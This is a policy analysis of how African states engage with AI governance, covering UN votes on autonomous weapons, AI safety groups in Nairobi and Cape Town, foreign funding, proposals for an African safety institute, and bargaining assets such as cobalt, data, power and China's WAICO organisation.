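African states often ask for law rather than funding when the subject is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The African Union has called for a binding agreement on these weapons. Members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, met in Freetown in April 2024 and called for negotiations on one.

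In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. States warned of an arms race, escalation, miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, they asked negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of an international instrument, with a view to later negotiations. The UN has 139 members outside Africa, so at least 17 African states must have voted in favour, and at most 13 voted against or abstained.

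African support isn't unanimous. Mali and Niger voted against the committee's first such resolution in 2023, together with Russia, Belarus and India.

Progress on other military uses of AI has been slower. According to the United Nations, a separate 2025 text provides for informal exchanges in Geneva, where states can share views on a report by the Secretary-General. The exchanges don't commit any state to a treaty.

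Many African governments are willing to support hard limits on autonomous weapons, which counts against the claim that they avoid high-stakes AI risks or prefer soft rules on every subject. It is weaker evidence that they would support hard limits on frontier AI. A drone that picks its own targets doesn't need a frontier model. Armed groups already use drones against African troops, and African states have a long tradition of disarmament diplomacy, including a treaty that makes the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They have no comparable experience or tradition that would prompt them to regulate frontier AI laboratories in California.

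A ban on certain weapons also does not harm a farm advice service or a language dataset. Some African officials may worry that rules for frontier models would harm such projects by making AI scarcer or more expensive.

### What the votes can't tell us

A government's vote doesn't show its reasons. An African state could vote for the Russian draft because it likes the UN, because Russia trains its soldiers, or because it is tired of Western objections. Mills presents the draft as part of a Chinese push for UN-centred rules. China does favour such rules, but Kommersant doesn't list it among the co-sponsors.

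Changes in voting alignment over time can also mislead. The United States led the first AI resolution in 2024, then voted against appointing the panel's members in 2026. An African government that supported both would appear to have moved away from the United States, even though most of the change was in the US position.

A single label explains little about Ramaphosa's positions. At the BRICS summit, he backed China's AI plan (Patel, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*) and quoted an American chief executive with approval. Eight days later, he signed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative.

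Absences are harder still to interpret. A diplomat may have had another meeting or no instructions from home. Some governments can't vote because they owe the UN two years' contributions or more. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had just paid enough to get below that limit.

Explanations of vote are more useful than the votes themselves for understanding a government's reasons. Zambia's abstention was hard to interpret until its delegate mentioned funding. But governments choose which reasons to give in public, and few would admit to trading a vote for support on something else.

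No UN vote so far has required African governments to take a position on frontier risk itself, so a resolution on frontier models would be a better test of their views. If Kenya or South Africa turned the September call into a draft resolution that included mandatory testing, other African governments would have to decide where they stand.

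## Who in Africa works on advanced AI risk?

A few small groups in Africa work on advanced AI risk, mostly in Nairobi and Cape Town and mostly with foreign funding. They differ widely in how much weight they give existential risk, but some people are involved in several of them.

### Nairobi

The ILINA Program, which began around 2022, teaches African students and recent graduates about catastrophic risk and pays some of them to do research. In 2024 it offered fellows $3,500 each to work on AI, pandemics or animal welfare (ILINA Program, 2024). Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and is now a PhD student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

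The ILINA Program accepts the existential-risk frame more openly than any other group described here. One topic in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is how to get governments in the Global South "to be more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. Researchers should be free to question the premise that these governments are not concerned enough.

A later list, the ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, is closer to problems an African official might have. Its seven areas include African AI policy, the effect of EU law on countries that copy it, threats specific to the Global South, and whistleblowing. Many laws protect an employee who reports a danger on "reasonable belief", and ILINA wants fellows to work out what that means when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

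ILINA has published a critique of the Continental Strategy by Grace Chege, and Abungu co-wrote the paper by Ireri and colleagues on severe risk.

### Cape Town and Stellenbosch

AI Safety South Africa does more technical work. It has taught two introductory courses with over 100 participants each, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund, where donors back individual projects. Its clearest result is a three-month research fellowship that ended in April 2026. The fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants, and its ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*).

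The fellows studied how AI agents deal with one another and with people. Omer Abead, for example, presented a way to test whether an agent shares private information appropriately with other agents. A clinic's agent might need to tell a hospital's agent about a patient's allergy, but not about her divorce. The fellowship also offered topics such as "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of the economy and government.

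The physicist and mathematician Jonathan Shock directs the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, which supported the fellowship. The initiative also runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance. The partners launched the hub on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). Canadian and British development money pays for the hub, and UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours places, four master's places and one PhD place.

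The hub's research is mostly about present harms, including gender-based violence and disinformation in African languages (UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*). But it also plans to offer a technical AI safety course in the mathematics department, so its students could go on to work on either present harms or technical safety.

The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University works on alignment. Gray Manicom studies the internal workings of models to learn how to adapt them to African settings. Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray want to split the scoring system used to train a model to behave well into moral components, so that an auditor can see which values the system rewards.

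### The policy institutes

The Global Center on AI Governance produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 138 countries. Its chief executive, Rachel Adams, was also a lead drafter of the Continental Strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). Simple ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why the strategy has a single line on existential risk, though many other people shaped the text. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the centre asked for the evidence on AI, including evidence on safety testing, to be appraised separately for each region.

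Research ICT Africa approaches AI risk through digital policy and economic justice. According to the organisation, its researcher Scott Timcke said at a September 2025 webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". He wants AI policy to cover labour markets and dependence on foreign data, but he also called safety an area "we cannot afford to neglect".

| Group | Main approach | Sign of activity in 2026 |
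|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Law, governance, threat models | New grant, around August |
| AI Safety South Africa | Training, AI agents | Fellowship, January to April |
| UCT AI Initiative | Present harms, technical courses | Call for master's fellows, August |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Index, policy advice | Partner in the Cape Town hub |
| Research ICT Africa | Policy research, justice | Named conference fellows, March |
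| Policy Innovation Lab | Interpretability, alignment | Workshop, March |

These groups don't split into one camp worried about extinction and another worried about bias. Abungu, Adams, Shock and Timcke all put their names to the same 2025 plan for African AI safety. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI doesn't fit the split either. At the same webinar as Timcke, he warned that someone could already use AI to design toxic agents nobody is prepared for.

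### Smaller groups, and other languages

AI Safety East Africa has trained 40 people from Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Sudan, 22 of whom finished the course (Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa*). Volunteers run it and were asking for money to keep basic operations going and reduce burnout.

Nigeria has at least two groups. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* says the group has six leaders and hopes to start a network of hubs with people in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Manifund's *Learn & Launch* says its organisers held Nigeria's first AI safety summit and got the head of NITDA, the government's technology agency, to speak. That contact may help a small group more than another research paper would.

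All these groups publish in English, which limits whom they reach in Dakar or Algiers. The closest Morocco has to a counterpart is the National Human Rights Council, a state body. According to Segun and co-authors, it published a report calling for "Human Rights by Design" in AI and set up a scientific committee to carry out the recommendations. This work is closer to the Cape Town hub's than to ILINA's.

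### The five-point plan

The plan that Abungu and the others signed is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Samuel Segun and 24 co-authors. It has five parts:

1. Governments base AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. A new African AI safety institute studies risks, tests models and advises governments.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups teach people what AI can do and how to recognise fakes.
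4. An early-warning system detects AI-driven threats, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
5. The African Union holds an annual forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years and a yearly report on risks and incidents.

Only the institute would deal directly with frontier models. Segun and co-authors want it to evaluate these models as well as those developed in Africa. Their "early warning" software would spot deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time on social media, messaging services and radio, not dangerous new abilities in AI models.

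A government could misuse that system, because software that finds inflammatory messages in Oromo can also find criticism of the government in Oromo. Segun and co-authors report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts, and that activists fear police use of facial recognition in Uganda. But they don't explain who would stop a government from using the early-warning system in the same way. Leaving the system with journalists and researchers, and limiting it to public posts, would be safer.

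The plan also has no budget or order of priority. A human rights law, a school curriculum and a laboratory involve different ministries, so a government that supports all five points still has to decide where to begin.

### Where the 26.8 per cent comes from

Segun and co-authors write that only 26.8 per cent of states showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. That is 11 of the 41 African countries in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which was published in 2024 and used data collected between November 2021 and November 2023.

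The figure is three years old and predates the Continental Strategy, Kenya's membership of the network of safety institutes and South Africa's draft AI policy framework. It also leaves out 14 of the African Union's 55 members. Depending on how many of those 14 were active, the share for the whole continent could have been anywhere from 20 to 45 per cent.

But a single project was enough for a country to qualify. Only Kenya combined a government framework, government action and work outside government, and its framework was a digital plan that called for a future strategy to keep AI safe. A summary of the paper by the Global Center on AI Governance names only five states with "meaningful activity". The index is good evidence that most governments had barely started by 2023. It can't show how many could test a frontier model, though probably none could.

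### Who should run an African safety institute?

An institute under the African Union could speak for 55 states and spread the cost among them. But the AU has been slow to set up the safety centre it promised, and members might try to block findings about their own surveillance systems.

Wiaterek and colleagues suggest a quicker regional route through the Africa AI Council, a body started by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries. They propose a temporary working group, followed by a permanent task force that the council would set up to help countries build their own safety units. The task force would eventually become a forum where those units share what they learn. This plan depends on the council taking an interest in AI's dangers, though it exists mainly to promote AI.

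National bodies can start sooner and can write tests into government contracts. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026), though an AI agency is not necessarily a safety institute. Eswatini's new centre plans to test systems against local conditions, and one of its aims is to depend less on foreign assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). However, the centre will also help businesses and public bodies adopt AI (allAfrica, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, 2026), so it would have a reason to pass systems it had helped install.

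A network of universities would be the easiest to start, because Cape Town and Stellenbosch already have researchers and students. Professors can also criticise a minister more safely than the minister's staff can, at least in some countries. But a university can't make a company hand over an unreleased model, and its grants run out.

The best option is probably for universities to run the tests under a formal mandate from the AU or Smart Africa. The mandate would give the universities some standing with companies and guarantee their right to publish.

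Staff would be the main cost. The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500 per person for three months, including housing, travel and management. At that rate, 20 researchers would cost about $1.6 million a year, or $30,000 for each AU member. The actual cost would be higher because experienced evaluators earn far more than fellows. The fellowship budgeted only 2 per cent for computing, about $410 per person, and relied on donated chips for the rest of its computing needs.

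Access to models may be harder to get than money. Anyone can test an open-weight model or pay to use a commercial one, but testing before release, or with the safeguards switched off, needs the developer's consent. Segun and co-authors say the institute should secure computing power but don't explain how it would get this kind of access. Kenya's contacts with other governments' institutes could help.

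### Does foreign money set the agenda?

| Recipient | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | $369,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | $325,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Cecil Abungu, for a fellowship | $294,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety South Africa | $134,000 | UK AI Security Institute |
| AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, and Open Philanthropy is an American grant-maker. Wiaterek co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn's two grants among recommendations totalling $34.3 million. ILINA's share was about 1 per cent of that total, less than a fifth of the share for the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress.

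Some of this money is for work on particular subjects. Open Philanthropy gave Abungu his grant for a fellowship on "effective altruism and longtermism" for students across English-speaking Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about human extinction. The Cape Town fellows likewise worked mainly on topics that fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's research aims.

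But groups that concentrate on present harms rely on foreign funders too. Canada's International Development Research Centre funds the Cape Town hub, and one of its employees co-wrote the five-point plan. Google's charitable arm is paying for a programme to teach advanced AI at African universities, which reached lecturers from five South African universities in November (Whitehead (2026), in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*). Any objection to ILINA's work on extinction because of its foreign funding would also apply to much of the work on disinformation.

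Funders probably have more influence over which groups survive than over what any one researcher believes. Akogo realized that his own software could design toxins without an Estonian donor prompting him, and ILINA's topics have become more African while its funding has stayed foreign. Still, no African government appears among these groups' funders. A government that wants different research could fund some, and even $100,000 a year would let a minister choose a few of the research questions.

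### Do the trained researchers leave?

Some Africans who work on AI risk take jobs abroad, and fellowship programmes count this as a success. In its appeal for $12,000 stipends, ILINA cites its record of helping Africans "join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organizations" (Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*). Many of those organisations are in Britain or the United States. Segun and co-authors say that experts in the diaspora do much of the existing work on African AI safety, and four of the paper's 25 authors list a European university affiliation.

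Researchers who leave Africa can still contribute from abroad. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying at Cambridge, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who works in Luxembourg, sits on the UN's scientific panel. They may have more influence on frontier policy there than at home, but they are less useful to a ministry that needs someone on site when a hospital's AI system fails.

Researchers also come to Africa from abroad. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, planned to host about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend of $3,000 a month plus housing. It accepted applicants from every country. AI Safety South Africa also promotes the city to researchers who have trouble getting visas elsewhere. Most of these visitors will presumably go home, but local students can meet them without a British or American visa.

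ILINA and AI Safety South Africa advertise where their alumni went but not how many stayed in Africa, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. The loss might be tolerable. If the groups trained ten capable researchers a year and six left, 20 would remain after five years, enough to staff the institute costed above. But those 20 would need somewhere to work in the meantime, and most jobs testing frontier models are in London and San Francisco.

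## Is Africa a rule-taker on advanced AI, and what could it bargain with?

A *rule-taker* is a country that must accept rules and standards it had little part in making. Most African states are rule-takers on frontier AI, and so are most states elsewhere. African governments have several things that others want, but few of these matter much to the companies that build frontier models. No African government seems to have traded any of these things for a say in how companies test those models.

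### How rules made elsewhere reach Africa

A few governments and companies are writing the first tests, safety frameworks and laws for advanced AI. These rules spread because people elsewhere want to sell to the countries that wrote them, or buy products designed around them. Once a ministry has built its services on such a product, switching is expensive. A government that gets involved late will usually find it easiest to adapt to the existing rules.

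The best-known account of this kind of influence is legal scholar Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes three centres of digital power: an American model led by private companies, a Chinese one that combines state direction with industrial capacity, and a European one that relies mostly on regulation. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) explains how each reaches other countries. American companies run platforms and cloud services abroad, Chinese loans and equipment have shaped telecommunications and public infrastructure, and foreign firms obey European law to keep access to the European market.

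Mills notes that the EU's AI Act, for example, applies to systems used in the EU wherever their makers are. A Nairobi company that sells recruitment software to a German employer will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems once they apply. The company would probably rather maintain one version than two, so Kenyan job applicants might get some European protections without a Kenyan law requiring them.

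Public contracts can have a similar effect. In March the Smart Africa alliance agreed with MeetKai, an American company, to pilot "sovereign" AI systems for public services in five African countries, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai Launch Sovereign AI Infrastructure Pilot in Five African Countries*. The Africa AI Council will supervise the project, but the systems run on MeetKai's MKA1 technology. MeetKai's choices about what the systems log or refuse could become the default in all five countries unless the contracts set different rules.

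Suppose a ministry pays $200,000 a year for a chatbot, and a rival offers one that is easier to audit for $150,000. If moving records, retraining staff and repeating the language tests costs $300,000, the ministry would need six years of savings to recover the money, so it may well stay with the first supplier.

Iluobe and Selvan call the wider problem lock-in. Infrastructure, standards and relationships are hard to reverse once established, so governments that put off thinking about long-term risks may have fewer options later. They also warn of "governance dependency", in which foreign rules shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

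The argument is plausible, but they give no example of an African government that tried to change course on AI and couldn't. Frontier rules are changing quickly. The United States published and withdrew its rule on chip exports within four months, and the summit declarations stopped mentioning catastrophic risk within two years. Models are often fairly easy to replace, because many applications can send the same question to a different company's model. Lock-in is more likely to come from cloud storage, data formats and long contracts, and a government can address these before it signs.

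### What the count of 118 countries shows

Critics most often cite the UN advisory body's 2024 count of 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Of the other 75 UN members, seven took part in all of the initiatives and 68 in only some.

Twenty-two of Africa's 54 UN members have now signed at least one of the four summit declarations or the agreement that founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The other 32, including Ghana, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, have signed none of them.

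Twelve African states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but that doesn't show that any of them helped write it. African experts have somewhat more influence on the UN's scientific panel, where Tombe and Kilungu count eight Africans among the forty members. That is 20 per cent of the panel, while African states make up 28 per cent of the UN's membership.

### Has a foreign AI rule changed African law?

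There is no clear case yet of a foreign law on frontier AI changing an African one, so the best evidence comes from data protection. Pollicy (2025) describes a "Brussels Effect" on African data laws, using Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 closely follows the EU's data protection regulation, and Kenya has been seeking formal EU recognition that it protects data adequately. Recognition would make it easier for European companies to send customer data to Kenyan call centres, so Kenya has a commercial reason to keep its law close to Europe's.

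Kenya's AI bill may be a second case of rule-taking. It puts extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, the category at the centre of the EU's Act. But other countries use the same term, and Parliament could still change the bill.

Foreign ideas have already shaped the African Union's policy, but not through coercion. The Union needed a list of threats for its strategy and chose to borrow from one in a British government discussion paper.

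### Is it so bad to take other people's rules?

Most countries take most of their technical rules from elsewhere. Norway and New Zealand don't build frontier models either, and European regulators can do little about a model that an American company uses only internally. But Norway has access to the EU's market and the money to hire its own experts, while Chad has neither.

Adopting good rules made elsewhere also takes few resources. Most countries lack the engineers to check a new airliner's design from scratch, so they rely heavily on the aviation authority of the country that built it. This usually works well, and an African government could rely on foreign regulators' checks of frontier models in much the same way.

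Ethiopia had accepted the American regulator's mistaken certification of the Boeing 737 MAX when one of the planes crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft before the American regulator acted, and Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States. Ethiopia could respond this way because it had its own airline and aviation authority, but African governments mostly lack the equivalent for AI.

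TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* comes from a school of legal scholars who study how international law has served colonial powers. It argues that the Global North's priorities shape AI rules and that poorer countries risk becoming more technologically dependent. This fairly describes who wrote the rules, but it doesn't show that a particular rule is bad for Africans. The critique applies better to a damage threshold of $1 billion than to mandatory tests of whether AI can help someone make biological weapons.

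Spiniello is more hopeful. She accepts that a few actors control infrastructure and agendas, but objects that Bradford's account makes everyone else look like a recipient. She thinks the African Union can influence norms without becoming a fourth empire. Its AI strategy is part of a wider set of texts that also covers data, cybersecurity and freedom of expression. These texts let member states agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages.

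This has worked to some extent on development, which African states have helped to keep at the centre of UN texts on AI, but the AU still has no position on severe risk for its members to coordinate on. The AU is also slow. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, needed only fifteen ratifications but took nine years to get them.

A lack of enforcement weakens the AU's example too. APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* describes a five-day exercise in Accra this autumn, in which regulators, campaigners, company staff and others reviewed the Continental Strategy. A participant concluded that the strategy makes strong commitments on rights and inclusion but has few binding or funded ways to keep them. Other countries have less reason to copy a norm that its creators haven't put into practice. Turobov similarly finds that the AU asserts an African approach to AI before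 it has the means to sustain one.

### What African states could bargain with

An asset gives a government bargaining power over AI if somebody who matters in AI needs it, if that person can't easily get it elsewhere, and if the states that have it can act together. Africa's assets do unevenly on this test:

| Asset | Who needs it | How easily could they replace it? | Can African states act together? |
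|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Battery makers and Chinese refiners | Slowly, with other batteries | Congo can act alone |
| Tantalum | Makers of electronics, including AI chips | Fairly easily in AI's small amounts | Congo and Rwanda are in conflict |
| UN votes | Governments seeking UN support | With difficulty | Often |
| Customers | Consumer platforms, and increasingly AI companies | Easily today, less so as incomes grow | Rarely so far |
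| Language and health data | Developers, drug companies and health agencies | Varies by language and disease | Rarely so far |
| Data labour | AI and social media companies | Easily | They compete |
| Sites with cheap power | Data centre companies | Fairly easily | They compete |

### How much cobalt and tantalum does AI use?

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can use this position. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The quota for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what Congo mined in 2024. The price of cobalt more than doubled during 2025.

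But AI hardware needs very little cobalt. Some chips contain it in very thin layers around their wiring. Data centres' backup batteries may also contain it, although many are lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries, which have none.

A 100-megawatt data centre with five minutes of battery backup would need about 8,300 kilowatt-hours of storage. If its batteries used 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, they would contain about 1.7 tonnes. Building a hundred such centres in a year would take about 170 tonnes, or less than 0.2 per cent of Congo's quota. Congo's real bargaining power is over companies that make electric cars, phones and jet engines, and over the Chinese firms that own several of its largest mines and refine most of its cobalt. That power may also shrink, since many new electric cars use batteries without cobalt.

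Tantalum is more closely tied to computing. Manufacturers use it in small components that steady the electric current and in a thin barrier that keeps copper wiring from contaminating the silicon around it. Congo and Rwanda usually mine more than half of the world's supply of around 2,000 tonnes a year.

If each AI chip and its share of the server needed 10 grams of tantalum (an invented figure), ten million chips would use 100 tonnes, about 5 per cent of world supply. At $400 a kilogram, each chip's tantalum would cost $4. The chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker could easily absorb a tenfold rise in the tantalum price. A quota that raised the price would hurt makers of cheap electronics long before it slowed a frontier laboratory.

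Only a refusal to sell would put pressure on chip companies, and they could probably get tantalum from stockpiles, recycled metal, or mines in Brazil and elsewhere. Congo and Rwanda would also have to cooperate, but Congo accuses Rwanda of backing the rebels who captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest tantalum mines, in 2024.

Data centres use much more copper than either metal. Congo and Zambia together mine about a sixth of the world's copper, but Chile mines more than the two combined.

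Congo has already used its minerals to bargain with the United States. A strategic partnership signed in December 2025 gives American investors preferential access to some of Congo's minerals. In return, the Congolese government hoped for investment and help in ending the war in the east, which were sensible aims but unrelated to frontier safety. The same month, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, including minerals, but no African country was a founding member.

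### Customers and data

More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, and about half are under 20. Companies that want users in 2040 have good reason to attract young Africans now. But present spending matters more in a negotiation, and Africa's economy is only about a seventh the size of the EU's. A frontier developer could leave most African countries without losing enough revenue to concern its investors.

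African governments would have more bargaining power if they acted together. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $10 million in Kenya and $150 million across Africa, and that meeting a demanding local testing rule costs $20 million a year. If Kenya alone imposes the rule, complying costs more than the developer earns there, so it does better to leave. If the whole continent adopts one version of the rule, the developer should still profit by staying. The African Union has no power to impose such a rule, but several governments could put the same clause in their contracts.

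A large country can sometimes bargain alone. Nigerian regulators have fined Meta more than $220 million since 2024. Meta said in court papers that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but it stayed. Nigeria had tens of millions of users and a local advertising market to bargain with. An AI company with few paying customers there would have less to lose by leaving.

Developers want African-language data, but it makes up a tiny part of what they train on, and they can often get it free or in return for a grant. According to Tombe and Kilungu, Google is funding a Masakhane hub that covers more than 40 African languages. This work is useful, but if a government later tries to charge for data in those languages, Google may already have it.

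Health data could be worth more. Africans are genetically more diverse than people on any other continent, which makes their data valuable for developing medicines, and health agencies everywhere want early news of outbreaks. In December 2025 Kenya agreed to a health deal with the United States that included $1.6 billion over five years and data sharing. A Kenyan judge soon suspended the data sharing on privacy grounds. The case shows that a foreign government will ask for health data when it offers money, and that the data in an important sense belongs to patients, who may not want a minister to trade it.

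But most frontier developers don't need Kenyan patient records to build their next model, so such data is more useful for bargaining over vaccines or medical AI than over loss of control of AI.

### Workers and electricity

Workers in Nairobi have labelled data and filtered horrific material for OpenAI and Meta, but they are easy to replace. Some of Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and companies can also hire in India or the Philippines. A Kenyan rule on counselling or minimum pay would therefore work better if Ghana and Uganda adopted it too. Even then, it would mainly improve working conditions and give governments little leverage over developers, who increasingly use AI models to label data and pay specialists for the rest.

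Electricity looks more promising, because data centre companies are short of it and a company can train a model far from its users. Ethiopia inaugurated a dam in September 2025 that can generate just over 5,000 megawatts, about ten times what a very large AI campus uses. Kenya has geothermal power, and Congo has one of the world's best undeveloped hydropower sites at Inga Falls.

A company building AI data centres needs reliable transmission lines, fibre cables, chips and courts it trusts. Texas and the Gulf states can offer most of these, so sites in Kenya or Ethiopia are fairly easy to replace. The electricity a data centre uses also has other uses in countries where many homes have no power.

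A host government gains some bargaining power once an investor has built a data centre. The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of shift the "obsolescing bargain". An investor can demand good terms before it spends anything, but it can't move a mine or power plant after building it, so the government's position gradually becomes the stronger one. This applies only partly to data centres. The building and grid connection stay where they are, but the chips are most of the cost, and the company can ship them out or let them go out of date.

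Unlike the other assets, hosting would give a state legal authority over the machines. Ethiopia could require notice of large training runs and allow inspectors into the building. It would be wise to put these terms in the first contract, because changing them later would frighten other investors.

### How the African Group moved tax talks to the UN

African states have used their votes to change who writes the rules on at least one subject, the taxation of multinational companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had long led international work on these rules. Many African governments thought the OECD's rules let them tax too little of the profit that companies made in their countries. They wanted the UN to take over because every member state has a vote there.

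The African Group introduced a resolution on tax cooperation in 2022, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The next year the Group asked for a convention, and the Second Committee approved the request by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions, despite opposition from most rich countries.

The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* reports that in November 2024 the committee approved terms of reference for the negotiations by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions. Nigeria had presented the text for the African Group. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States voted against. As many countries voted in favour as the year before, but most of the previous year's opponents abstained.

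Much of the dispute was about how the negotiators would make decisions. The European Union wanted the text to refer to broad consensus, which would have made it harder for the majority to outvote rich countries. It asked for separate votes on two paragraphs, and the committee kept them by 119 votes to 48 and 121 to 47. Britain complained that the text included none of the six changes it had proposed to an earlier draft. Singapore voted for the text but warned that solutions would work better if countries agreed on them together.

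Singapore had a point, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, even if a majority can start the negotiation. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and they are due to finish in 2027.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

The starting position is similar in that small groups made the early rules and most countries weren't in them. If all 193 UN members voted for or against a resolution, it would need 97 votes to pass by a simple majority, and the African Group could supply 54 of them. The Group has also shown it can pursue a subject for several years and keep other developing countries on its side.

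Kenya can tax the profits an American company makes in Kenya even if the United States rejects the tax convention, but it can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. If the United States and China stay out of an AI treaty, its members will have rules for testing frontier models but no right to see the models before release.

A treaty could partly get around this by restricting what its members buy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. An AI convention could similarly require public bodies to buy only models that had passed an agreed test. African countries would help vote in the rule, and their purchases would give companies a small reason to follow it. Companies would have a much stronger reason if India, Brazil or the EU joined.

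The African Group would also need a text. The Global Center on AI Governance offers one starting point in its submission to the UN, where it asks for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to build computing power in poorer countries. The Group of 77 has worked hard on funding but has asked for nothing comparable to red lines. The call that Ruto and Ramaphosa signed in September includes a demand for mandatory testing, which Kenya and South Africa could bring to the African Group.

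### China's new organisation and the other offers

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN's first Global Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ten were African: Algeria, Cameroon, the Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

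SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, of which 35 per cent are African states, compared with 13 per cent of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco and Rwanda are not on the list, and neither are the United States and most of Europe.

The organisation has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It plans to train people and share technology, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. Its agreement also promises AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

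This is close to what African governments have been asking for. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining WAICO reflected the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026). *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) presents the organisation as a response to the exclusion of 118 countries, with more emphasis on technology transfer than on safety and rights.

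African members could still end up as rule-takers in Shanghai. SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether the organisation will be truly pluralist or whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, and has the most AI technology to share.

It is too early to tell. China ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026) and was the first of the 38 founding members by then to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The African signatories therefore still had to decide whether to ratify. China wants them to, so this is a good time for them to ask for something in return.

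They could ask for safety work that suits them, such as a working group under the council to test Chinese open-weight models like Qwen in African languages. African developers already build on these models, and small ones have handled harmful requests in those languages badly. Chinese companies could share how they trained the safeguards, and African researchers could report what failed. China might well agree, because it wants its models to spread and this work would improve them.

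Other governments are making offers too. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa's algorithms?* (2026) describes Gulf states, China and the United States as buying influence with data centres and AI infrastructure, with little regulation. Saudi Arabia chairs the Digital Cooperation Organization's new executive committee, and four of its seven members are African (Ghana, Rwanda, Djibouti and Morocco). The organisation adopted a declaration on responsible AI in Kuwait in February, according to Ghana News Agency's *Digital Cooperation Organization adopts Kuwait Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026). SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) reports that BRICS is also trying to move the debate towards digital sovereignty and development rights.

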